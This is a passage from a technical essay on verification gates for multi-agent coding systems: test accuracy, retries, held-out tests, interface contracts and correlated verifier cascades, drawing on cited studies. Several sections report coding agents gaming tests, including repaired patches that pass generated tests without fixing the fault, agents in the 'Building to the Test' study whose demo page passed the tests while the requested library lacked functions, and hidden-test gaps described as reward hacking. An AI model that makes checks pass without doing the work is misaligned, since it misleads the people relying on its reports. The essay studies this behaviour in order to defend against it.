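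OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated process with a final human judgment flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and a separate group of engineers flagged 249. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-bench Pro attempts it reviewed.

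This casts doubt on the exact scores of iCAT-agent and DeskCheck, but less on whether they beat the systems they were compared with, since each was scored with the same reference tests as its competitors. The comparison could still mislead if one system is better at meeting unstated requirements. For example, iCAT-agent's Explorer might find naming conventions in the repository that help a patch pass an overly strict test.

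Reference tests can also be too weak, so that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers named low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, and UTBoost's extra tests had already exposed wrong patches that earlier versions of SWE-bench accepted. When a gate catches a real fault on such a task and the agent repairs it, the score may not change.

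## How much one gate can improve reliability

A gate makes the code it passes more reliable, but on some tasks it returns nothing. Retries supply most of the missing results. They do not make the accepted code more accurate, and they make it less accurate when some tasks are harder than others.

### Accuracy and finished tasks

Let p be the share of a sub-agent's attempts that are correct before any check. The gate accepts a share β of the correct attempts and a share α of the wrong ones, so the share of accepted code that is correct is

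**r = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)**

With p = 0.9, β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, 1,000 tasks attempted once each produce 900 correct programs and 100 wrong ones. The gate accepts 810 of the correct programs and 30 of the wrong ones. Of these 840 accepted programs, 96.4% are correct, so the error rate of the returned code falls from 10% to 3.6%. But only 810 tasks now have correct code, compared with 900 without the gate. If a person can take over the 160 tasks that returned nothing, r is the figure that matters, but otherwise the gate has made things worse.

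*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports an example of this loss, with a language model instead of tests judging the patches. On SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task, discarding the patches that the judge scored below 0.5 lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the ratio of correct to wrong code. A gate multiplies the odds by β/α. Here β/α is 3, so odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1. With β fixed at 0.9, r takes these values:

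| Correct before the gate | α = 0.3 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.4% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 96.8% |
| 20% | 42.9% | 69.2% | 88.2% |

Lowering α from 0.3 to 0.1 triples the odds, while raising β from 0.9 to 1 improves them by only 11%. A higher β mainly increases the number of tasks that return a result.

A gate barely improves reliability when α is close to β. The lowest α implied by Lin and colleagues' experiment is 0.81. With that α, β = 1 and p = 0.7, the gate raises reliability only from 0.7 to r = 0.74.

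### What retries can and cannot do

Suppose the system throws away each rejected program and has the sub-agent write a new one from the description, until one passes. (Repairing the rejected program follows the different formula given earlier.) Each attempt passes with probability s = pβ + (1 − p)α, which is 0.84 in the example. The chance of ending with correct code within N attempts is

**r × (1 − (1 − s)^N)**

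Iyengar derives this for a system that picks at random among the accepted programs, which gives the same result as taking the first one. In the example, it works out as follows:

| Attempts allowed | Correct code | Wrong code | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 3.0% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| No limit | 96.4% | 3.6% | 0% |

The second attempt more than makes up for the correct programs that the gate rejected. After that, the success rate levels off at r. A program accepted on the tenth attempt has the same 3.6% chance of being wrong as one accepted on the first, because rejections don't change how the sub-agent writes code or how the gate checks it.

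If the gate cannot rank the programs that pass, generating more programs after it accepts the first one has no benefit. Iyengar calculated that, on programming-contest problems, stopping at the first accepted program would save 5% to 25% of the budget with about the same success rate.

The ceiling hardly matters when there are few attempts and α is low. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N times α, compared with a gate that has the same β but never accepts wrong code. With five attempts and an α of 1%, the success rate falls by at most five percentage points.

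### Easy and hard tasks together

The calculation so far uses the same p for every task. Suppose instead that half the tasks are easy, with p = 0.95, and half are hard, with p = 0.2, and that β = 1 and α = 0.3 for both. With unlimited attempts, the returned code is correct on 98% of the easy tasks and 45% of the hard ones, which averages 72%. Putting the mean p of 0.575 into the formula gives 82%, which is too high.

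The 82% is accurate for code accepted on the first attempt. But nearly all the easy tasks then leave the loop, and 94% of the tasks that remain are hard:

| Accepted on attempt | Correct, share of all tasks | Wrong, share of all tasks | Accuracy of this code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 12.8% | 82% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 52% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 3.8% | 46% |
| 4 or later | 4.0% | 4.8% | 45% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt is barely worth making and a third isn't. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one attempt. The system should therefore record, for each attempt number, how often accepted code later proves wrong, because the overall average doesn't show the drop in reliability on later attempts.

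*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. When human experts re-marked answers that an automatic check had accepted, they found a larger share of wrong answers on problems that had needed more attempts. Language-model judges underestimated how often the accepted answers were wrong.

### The hope of scaling up attempts

In 2024, many researchers hoped that a cheap model with enough attempts could replace an expensive one. The best-known evidence came from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), in which DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model since retired, tried each SWE-bench Lite task up to 250 times. The share of tasks with at least one successful attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the tasks, at about a fifth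 of the cost of one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.7%.

These figures assume a perfect gate. The reference tests both picked the successful attempt and scored it, so r was 100% by definition. When Brown and colleagues had no such tests, most of the gain disappeared. On a set of mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the success rate from choosing an answer by majority vote or with a scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

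"Large Language Monkeys" also reports that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks had flaky tests, which can give different results on the same code. Some occasionally failed on the official fix. In two tasks involving Python sets, which have no fixed order, some generated patches passed only when the elements came out in the right order. Excluding the flaky tasks gave similar results overall, but the chance that a wrong program passes rises with the number of attempts. If the model cannot solve a task, a gate that accepts 1% of wrong programs has a 92% chance of accepting at least one in 250 attempts.

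The tests for contest problems had the opposite fault. On 35 of 122 problems, they rejected at least one solution known to be correct, for example because they accepted only one of several valid outputs.

### What false acceptances cost

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) directly measured the limit on how much one gate can improve reliability. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the gate, and the extended tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check whether accepted code was correct. For most models, they sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+.

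Code from weaker models was more often wrong even after it passed the gate. For several of these models, r was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt with no gate. Such a model cannot match that rate by retrying, however many attempts it makes. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues gave each accepted correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They didn't count computing time. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to attempt the task at all. For some models, accuracy fell only slowly with further attempts, so the best limit was much higher when the penalty was low.

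Uneven task difficulty explains the low limits. For Llama 3.1 8B, an estimated 58% of HumanEval tasks were easy, with an average p of 0.87, and the rest were hard, with an average p of 0.13. The estimated α was 0.25. These values are close to those in the example of easy and hard tasks.

Their "false positive rate" is 1 − r, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, not α, the share of wrong programs that are accepted. As models get stronger, 1 − r falls but α rises. Iyengar reanalysed their data for 17 models and found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is probably because a weak model's wrong programs tend to fail on almost any input, while a strong model's fail only in rare cases.

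Both findings can be true, because the stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, and β is 1, then r is 88% for the weak model and 95% for the strong one. So a better sub-agent improves the final result but makes the same tests less effective at catching its mistakes. Whoever runs the gate should measure α again after changing the sub-agent's model.

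### The ceiling with generated tests

That experiment used only tests that came with the benchmarks, and Stroebl and colleagues left generated tests as an open question. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) examined generated tests on repository tasks. For each of 449 bug reports, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the report and the original code. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed their generated test, but 50 of those failed the benchmark's tests, so r was 78%. With GPT-4o, r was 67%.

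The researchers also report that 229 of Claude's patches were correct before any repair. If both figures are right, the gate accepted 179 of 229 correct patches and 50 of 220 wrong ones, so β was about 0.78 and α about 0.23. The gate raised accuracy from 51% to 78% but discarded 50 correct patches.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compares generated and supplied tests on the same task collections. A compressed model with 7 billion parameters wrote 50 programs per task, and one was selected. With generated tests, the selection used CodeT's method, which is based on agreement between programs and tests. With supplied tests, it was the passing program that the model rated most likely.

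| Benchmark | One attempt | 50 attempts, generated tests | 50 attempts, supplied tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% |

Generated tests helped on all four collections, but on BigCodeBench they produced only a third of the gain from supplied tests. Many correct and wrong programs for BigCodeBench tasks had identical results on every generated test, so no way of counting passes could separate them. More attempts did not solve this. Even with 500 programs per task, the best possible choice based on the generated tests would have solved a share of tasks 5 to 19 percentage points below the share with at least one correct program.

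Smaller models can still catch up with larger ones when the gap is modest. With supplied tests, an uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model solved 62.7% of BigCodeBench with eight attempts, while a 32-billion-parameter model solved 56.6% with one. This is consistent with the ceiling, which prevents a smaller model from catching up only when the larger model's p is above the smaller model's r.

A generated test with one wrong expected result can also reject every correct program for a task, and the average β hides this. Suppose that p = 0.9 and that 60% of tasks have sound tests, with β = 1 and α = 0.3. The other 40% have a wrong test, with β = 0 and α = 0.05. The averages are β = 0.6 and α = 0.2, which would give an r of 96%. With three attempts, 96% of the returned code is correct, but 39% of tasks return nothing. With unlimited attempts, every task returns something, but only 58% of the code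 is correct, because the tasks with a wrong test now return incorrect code instead of nothing.

Wrong tests can be very common. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that checks written by models rejected 58% to 92% of correct solutions. After the researchers removed checks that rejected known correct solutions, the rate fell to 5% or less, but fewer checks remained. A validation agent seldom has known correct solutions to filter its tests with.

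Adding tests to an existing suite has a similar trade-off. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests lowered the average α from 8.3% to 2.1% on 300 problems. If half the programs were correct and β stayed at 1, this drop would raise r from 92% to 98%. But β did not stay the same on every problem. On 134 of the 257 problems that received new tests, those tests also rejected some solutions previously marked correct, though at least a few of those solutions were actually wrong.

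### Code that fits the tests and misses the request

When a sub-agent writes a fresh attempt without seeing the tests, faulty code can pass only by accident. But a sub-agent that repairs its code in response to failures is trying to pass the tests, so it may make them pass without fixing the fault. In effect, α rises during the repair loop.

Ahmed and colleagues saw this when they sent Claude's 220 rejected patches back for up to 15 rounds of repair, letting the model change either the patch or the test. Only 22 then passed, and 14 of those failed the benchmark's tests. So r was 36% for repaired patches, compared with 78% for patches that passed at once, though some of the difference must be because the repaired tasks were harder. The net gain was five solved tasks, after excluding patches that were already correct before the repair and subtracting two that the repair broke.

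One Django task was to display stored JSON data as valid JSON. The generated test checked only one ordinary value. The repaired patch handled that value, but for data that JSON cannot represent, it returned an empty placeholder instead of the ordinary text that the benchmark's tests required.

Testing through the wrong interface can cause a larger failure. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table as a reusable library in another web framework. The 222 tests of the table's behaviour ran on a demonstration page, because a library does nothing visible by itself. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. In half of those 12, the instructions warned that the tests were an aid and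 not the goal.

The agents scored between 148 and 189 without the tests, and 221 or 222 when they ran them. But in 7 of the 12 runs with access to the tests (5 of 6 with GPT-5.5 and 2 of 6 with Claude), at least one of four main functions, such as sorting or selecting rows, was missing from the library the user had asked for or was unused. The demonstration page implemented those functions itself, so it passed the tests even though the library did not work as a reusable product.

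The score did not reveal the problem. Ma and colleagues found it by reading where each function was implemented and then disabling the library's version. In one run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In another run, where the page did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

The experiment covers one task, with three runs for each combination of agent and instructions, so it cannot show how common the problem is. It also gives no reason to withhold all tests, because agents with access to them corrected dozens of faults per run. In four runs, the agent got a perfect score and all four functions worked through the library.

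Larger programs leave more room for this kind of gap. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. Nearly all agents came close to full marks on the visible tests. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, and further search did not reliably close it. Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, but some of it may be unfinished work, since features that work separately can fail together without any attempt to exploit the tests.

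### Keeping some checks out of the repair loop

The remedy is to hold some tests back. The validation agent writes two sets of tests before the sub-agent starts. The sub-agent gets feedback from the first set until its code passes, and the controller then runs the second set once as the final gate. For the interval function, the first set might include [1,3] and [3,5], and the second [10,12] and [12,20]. Code that handles only [1,3] and [3,5] as a special case would fail the second set.

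In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, 8 of the 22 repaired patches were correct. A gate with β = 0.9 and α = 0.3 would have accepted about seven of the correct patches and four of the wrong ones, raising r from 36% to 63%. The benefit would be smaller if both sets of tests had reflected the same misreading of the task.

A held-out test works only while the sub-agent doesn't see its results. If the controller sends the failure back for repair, the sub-agent will be trying to pass that test, so the next final check needs a new one. The controller can instead pass the task to a person, or start a fresh sub-agent a limited number of times without telling it what failed.

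Holding information back also costs some real repairs. Ahmed and colleagues hid the test from the model, and then also hid hints such as which line seemed faulty:

| What the model saw during repair | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: correct / wrong patches passing | GPT-4o: correct / wrong patches passing |
|---|---|---|
| Test and hints | 8 / 14 | 9 / 13 |
| Hints only | 5 / 13 | 5 / 12 |
| Only that the test had failed | 6 / 8 | 5 / 11 |

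Hiding all the tests from the sub-agent reduced the wrong patches from 27 to 19 across the two models, but it also reduced the correct ones from 17 to 11. Showing the sub-agent a good set of tests and keeping a different set for the final check is probably better than hiding them all.

Adding the project's existing tests to the final check takes little extra work. When Ahmed and colleagues let Claude repair its code against the benchmark's tests of the requested change, 13 of the 223 patches that passed still broke something that had worked before. New held-out tests are most useful when they combine features and use the product as its user would, for example by calling the library from a second, independent page.

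Good held-out tests are hard to produce. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) asked four coding agents to write checks for 291 requirements in real Python projects. No agent wrote checks that were both faithful and thorough for more than 63% of the requirements. Many checks tested for things that the requirement did not specify, or copied details of the working code that the agents had been shown. A wrong test does more damage in the final gate than in the repair loop, because the sub-agent never sees it and so cannot dispute it.

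## Gates between sub-agents and several gates in a row

Suppose a job has ten pieces and the finished program works only if all ten are right. If each piece is right 90% of the time, the whole is right 0.9^10 = 35% of the time. A gate with β = 0.9 and α = 0.3 raises each piece to 96.4% and the whole to 70%. Raising the whole to 95% requires each piece to be right 99.5% of the time, which, with the same β, requires an α of about 0.04.

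These figures assume that the sub-agents keep trying until every piece passes. With a limit of three attempts per piece, the combined result is correct 67% of the time, because some pieces fail all three attempts.

They also assume that faults in different pieces are independent, but some jobs are harder than others, so faults cluster. If pieces are right 98% of the time in half the jobs and 82% in the other half, the average is still 90%, but the whole is right 48% of the time without gates and 71% with them. Clustering raises the success rate without gates and reduces the gain from adding them.

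The most doubtful assumption is that pieces that are correct on their own also work together. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and concluded that skill at sub-tasks does not reliably lead to success on whole tasks. In one early example, GPT-4 met individual requirements of a travel plan fairly often but met all of them only 0.6% of the time.

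### Correct pieces that fail together

Suppose the coordinating agent needs the total number of hours that a calendar is busy. One sub-agent writes the `merge` function, which returns each block of time as a start and an end. Another writes this:

```python
def busy_hours(blocks):
    return sum(length for start, length in blocks)
```

`busy_hours` expects each meeting as a start and a length. Its test checks that `busy_hours([(9, 2), (14, 1)])` returns 3, and it passes. The tests for `merge` pass too, but `merge` returns each meeting as a start and an end. It combines meetings from 9 to 11 and from 10 to 12 into `(9, 12)`, and `busy_hours` then returns 12 instead of 3. Nothing crashes, and each function matches the description its author received.

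The remedy is a contract, a written statement of what one piece hands to another. It should cover units and meaning as well as types, because both formats here are pairs of numbers and a type check would accept either. With a contract, the validation agent can write two further tests:

```python
# Contract: a block is a (start, end) pair in hours, with start <= end

def test_contract():
    assert busy_hours([(9, 12)]) == 3

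def test_integration():
    assert busy_hours(merge([(9, 11), (10, 12)])) == 3
```

The contract test checks one piece against the agreement, so it can run before the other piece exists, and a failure points directly to `busy_hours`. The integration test runs the real pieces together. It comes later and its failures are harder to locate, but it can expose mismatches that nobody thought to cover in the contract.

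The coordinating agent should write the contract, since only it has the context for both sides. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system built on this idea. Its planner splits the job into pieces and specifies the name and format of every value passed between sub-agents. It also writes checks for each piece, some as Python assertions and some as instructions to a language model. A piece that fails any check is tried again, up to three attempts in all. If it still fails, the planner writes a new plan.

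Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with simpler systems on BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult Python tasks. GPT-4.1 did the planning and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini did the work:

| System | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 working alone | 36.5% |
| Planner and sub-agents, no checks | 28.4% |
| Planner and sub-agents, a general check of each piece | 28.4% |
| VeriMAP, no replanning | 31.1% |
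| VeriMAP | 40.5% |

The general check was a language model with tools that was given the instructions for the piece but no specific criteria, and it did not improve results. VeriMAP's advantage came mostly from replanning, which did not help the system with the general check, probably because the planner needed specific failures to know what to change. VeriMAP also sets the formats, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the checks. Splitting the job was not always worthwhile. With OpenAI's o3 as the stronger model, VeriMAP barely beat o3 working alone on these tasks and did worse than it on HumanEval.

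How often formatting errors cause failures depends heavily on the model. *MASLab* (2025), a comparison of multi-agent methods, examined the failures of one method running on Qwen-2.5-14B, a small model. On two of three question sets, more than half of the failures came from wrongly formatted output rather than wrong answers. Current models make far fewer formatting errors, but a correctly formatted number can still be ambiguous.

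Missing or faulty checks are common too. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025), experts labelled failures in seven multi-agent systems across more than 200 tasks. Missing or incomplete verification made up 8.2% of the labelled failures, and incorrect verification another 9.1%. These are shares of labels rather than of failed runs, and some of the same faults also appeared in successful runs, so the figures don't show what share of failed runs better gates would have prevented. That share could be higher than the combined 17%, because a good gate can also catch errors that began as a misunderstanding between agents.

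Dividing the work clearly helps before any test runs. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), a lead agent and its workers rebuilt programs from scratch. Adding workers to write code stopped helping beyond four, because they spread the program over more files that the lead then had to fit together. Workers were most useful for planning. A smaller benchmark supplies the file layout and empty functions, which are in effect a contract. On that benchmark, writing code became the most useful job to share out, although it has only 16 tasks.

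Integration tests that agents write can still leave large gaps. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) found that the agents' own test suites gave a misleading impression of completeness, because they did not always exercise the full behaviour of a feature. The researchers therefore used one of the programs to build real software, including the Linux kernel and 17 other packages such as PostgreSQL. Existing software is a good final test for such a tool because the people who wrote it knew nothing about the agents' contract.

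### Where to put the gates

A system can check each piece as it arrives, check the whole at the end, or do both. For the job with ten pieces, suppose every gate has β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, and that a rejection at the end means writing all ten pieces again:

| Gates | Whole job right | Pieces written per finished job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 10 |
| One at the end | 62% | 20 |
| One for each piece | 70% | 12 |
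| Both | 87% | 17 |

Gates on the pieces give a better result with less rewriting, because a rejection means redoing one piece instead of ten. The end check would lead to less rewriting if it could identify the faulty piece. The 87% is less certain than the other figures, because a program with several faults is easier to reject than a program with one, but the faults that reach the end have already passed a gate and may be hard to find.

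*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) compared a check at the end with a check at every handoff, in an experiment on financial reports, not code. Four agents worked in sequence. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a narrative and the fourth reviewed it. Just after the first agent finished, the researchers altered 346 numbers, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40%. In the final report, 60.7% of the errors survived with no check, 58.4% with a check at the end and 16.2% with a check at every handoff.

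The comparison favors the checks at each handoff, because they passed corrections to the next agent, while the end check came after the last agent and allowed no correction. The end check could not have removed any errors, so its 2.3-point difference from no check must be chance. An end check that sent the report back for repair might have done much better. The gates also compared numbers with known reference values, which a validation agent for new code does not have.

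Singh and Pawar advise putting the first gate early because it flagged 75.4% of the errors, compared with 51.7% for the second and 10.7% for the third. But these are shares of all 346 errors, and corrections had removed many of them before the later gates. Only 70.2% were still in the text at the second gate and 24.6% at the third. The three gates flagged roughly 78%, 74% and 43% of the errors still present, so the detection rate fell much less steeply than in the published figures.

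The error got harder to detect because each agent turned the numbers into something else. A wrong cost figure became a percentage change and then a sentence about rising costs, which left no figure to compare with the filing. In code, a faulty `merge` stays in the program as it was written, so a test at the end can still run it. Early gates on code are therefore probably more useful for reducing repair work than for detecting faults. The exception is when later code adapts to the fault, for example when another sub-agent notices that touching intervals stay separate and writes a workaround.

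No experiment on code seems to have moved the same gate from the handoffs to the end. The nearest is by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, who tried 17 ways of prompting or checking a single coding agent. They used seven models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with three runs per task. The ranges below cover the different versions of each method, averaged over the models:

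| Method | Terminal-Bench, points gained | SWE-bench Verified, points gained | Cost on Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders to check during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90 to 1.12 times |
| The agent rechecks its own work at the end | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | up to 1.76 times |
| A separate critic checks at the end | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 times |

The critic was Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheaper model that started with a fresh context, ran its own checks in the sandbox and returned its findings for repair. In one task, an agent translated a COBOL program into Python, and the translation passed the agent's own tests. The critic tried a subtraction that went below zero and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL format leaves out. The agent fixed this and solved the task.

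A late check worked well in this experiment. The financial experiment could not have shown this because its end check allowed no repair. However, these results do not show that late checks are better than early ones, because the experiment changed the checker as well as the timing. The reminders asked the agent to check its own work, while the critic was a different model. The experiment also had no handoffs between sub-agents.

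Agents seldom check their work early unless something makes them. In the same study, only 6% to 14% of code-editing turns were followed by a recognisable check before the next edit. For a job with several sub-agents, it makes sense to gate every piece that others will build on and to run integration tests as soon as two connected pieces exist.

### Sending a fault back to its source

When an integration test fails, the piece that produced the wrong result may not be the one at fault. Xu and Tai (2026), in *Meta-Agent*, describe a system that sorts failures by where they began. Their example is the function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold. One agent analyses the description, another plans the method, a third writes the code and a fourth checks it. If the code uses `<=` where it should use `<`, the repair depends on the reason:

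| Fault | What happened | Where the system sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The analyst noted the strict inequality, but the coder ignored it | To the coder, with the checker's feedback |
| Inherited | The analyst never noted it | To the analyst, and then to the coder again |
| Structural | No agent in the plan could plausibly fix the problem | To the planner, which rebuilds that part of the plan |

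If every failure went back to the coder, it would waste attempts on those caused by an incomplete analysis, because it would keep following that analysis. Replanning after every failure would discard good work.

A contract lets the controller tell these cases apart. If the input to the failing piece breaks the contract, the fault is inherited. If the input meets the contract but the output breaks it, the fault is local. If every piece meets the contract and the whole still fails, the contract is wrong or incomplete. In the calendar example, `merge` returned `(9, 12)`. If the contract specifies a start and an end, `busy_hours` has a local fault. If there is no contract, the fault is structural, and the coordinating agent has to choose a format before anyone edits the code.

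Meta-Agent's measured gains on code are small. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved 96.0% of HumanEval and 84.6% of MBPP, compared with 94.7% and 83.4% for AFlow, an earlier system that designs agent workflows automatically. Xu and Tai ran each benchmark once, and the HumanEval difference is about two problems. Removing verification while the system was building its agents lowered its score by 7.1 points on DROP, which tests reading rather than coding. No experiment removed the sorting of faults, so its own contribution is unknown. VeriMAP's improvement from 31.1% to 40.5% with replanning is better evidence that the planner should handle some persistent failures, although replanning also gave the system more attempts.

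### Why a second gate catches less than the first

If one gate leaves too many errors, one response is to add more gates. Suppose half of all programs are correct, and each gate accepts every correct program and 30% of the wrong ones. If the gates were independent, five in a row would accept only 0.3^5 = 0.24% of wrong programs, and 99.8% of the accepted programs would be correct.

Gates with the same weaknesses do much worse. Take 100 wrong programs, of which 60 have obvious faults that a gate accepts 10% of the time and 40 have subtle faults that it accepts 60% of the time. The average α is still 0.3, but it does not stay there:

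| Gates passed | Obvious faults left | Subtle faults left | Total left | Total if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 6 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 15 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

The first gate removes most of the obvious faults, so the faults that reach the second are mainly subtle, and it accepts half of them. Each later gate receives faults that are harder to detect than those that reached the gate before it.

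Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turns this into a general formula. Let α vary from one wrong program to another, and let m_k be the average of α^k, which is the share of wrong programs that pass k gates. If the gates accept all correct code, the earlier formula for the accuracy of accepted code becomes

**r_k = p / (p + (1 − p)m_k)**

Assuming that the gates are independent means replacing the average of α^k with the k-th power of the average α. The two are equal for one gate. For two or more, the true value, the average of α^k, is larger whenever α varies, so assuming independence makes the result too optimistic.

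The size of the error depends on the correlation ρ between two gates' verdicts on the same wrong program. For two gates, m_2 = ᾱ² + ρᾱ(1 − ᾱ), where ᾱ is the average α. With ᾱ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, this is 0.09 + 0.063 = 0.153, so the pair accepts 15.3% of wrong programs instead of 9%. For longer rows the full distribution of α matters. Han uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and gets these results for p = 0.5:

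| Gates | Correct, if independent | Correct, with ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 98.2% |

With five gates, the true error rate is about 20 times what you would calculate by assuming the gates fail independently. A team that accurately measured one gate's error rate and multiplied it across all five would therefore greatly underestimate the combined rate.

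Reliability also has a ceiling if there are faults that no gate can catch, such as when the sub-agent and all the test writers misread the task in the same way. If c is the share of wrong programs that every gate accepts, r cannot exceed p / (p + (1 − p)c), however many gates there are. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the ceiling is 91%.

When gates in a row use unit tests, each gate needs a separately written test suite, because rerunning a reliable suite gives the same verdict. Even separate suites may overlap heavily if one model wrote them all, so Han recommends changing the model or the source of evidence rather than adding more suites from the same model.

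Han tested the theory only on synthetic data drawn from the kind of distribution the theory assumes, so the tests show that the estimation method works, but not that real gates behave this way. Evidence from real agents is consistent with the theory but doesn't measure α. Zhang and colleagues found that average success on Terminal-Bench was 62.7% with one round of review, 65.6% with two and 66.1% with four. Samway and colleagues found that assigning more than four workers to verification brought no further benefit, because the extra workers added little new information about the program.

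### When extra gates do harm

Real gates also reject correct code, and this can make a long row of gates worse than a short one. Han gives an example in which gates accept 30% of wrong programs and 67% of correct ones on average, with both rates varying from program to program:

| Gates | Correct, if independent | Correct, in Han's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 77.6% |
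| 5 | 98.2% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 75.1% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 62.3% |

At first the gates remove wrong programs faster than correct ones. After about five gates, most of the remaining wrong programs are ones that nearly every gate accepts. Few correct programs are accepted that reliably, because in this example almost all of them have some chance of failing each new test suite. Another gate helps only if it accepts the surviving correct programs more often than the surviving wrong ones.

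Han's formula implies that retrying does not avoid this harm, because retries do not make the accepted code more accurate, whether there is one gate or several. Han suggests that retrying does avoid it, since a rejected correct program only requires another attempt. The harm disappears only if the gates stop rejecting correct code or somebody reviews the rejections.

The exact turning point depends on invented rates, so five is not a recommended number. The example does show that a good average is not enough to justify another gate, because the gate has to perform well on code that has already passed the others.

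### Measuring each gate

Estimating Han's correlation takes little data. The method is to run two separately written test suites on wrong programs that the sub-agent wrote, and count how often each suite accepts a program and how often both do. If each accepts 30% and both accept 15.3%, the correlation is 0.3. The programs have to come from the sub-agent because faults from elsewhere may be easier to catch. Estimating the ceiling takes far more data. In Han's simulations, it was hardly possible to distinguish faults that always passed from faults that passed 97% of the time with five verdicts per program, but it was possible with 50.

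A team also needs to know whether each gate is worth keeping. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested gates outside coding, on an agent that handled requests to a simulated airline. The airline's booking tools would carry out changes that company policy forbids. The gates were small programs that checked each change against the policy and the booking database before the tools made it. Four gates raised the success rate of an agent running on GPT-4o-mini from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain.

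The researchers then audited five candidate gates, including those four. They compared each blocked action with the benchmark's reference solution, and they also measured success with one gate removed at a time:

| What the gate checked | Actions blocked | Rightly blocked | Change in success when removed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a booking may be cancelled | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Whether the agent had read the record first | 90 | 78% | +3 |
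| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% | +3 |
| Rules for basic economy tickets | 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 100% | +4 |

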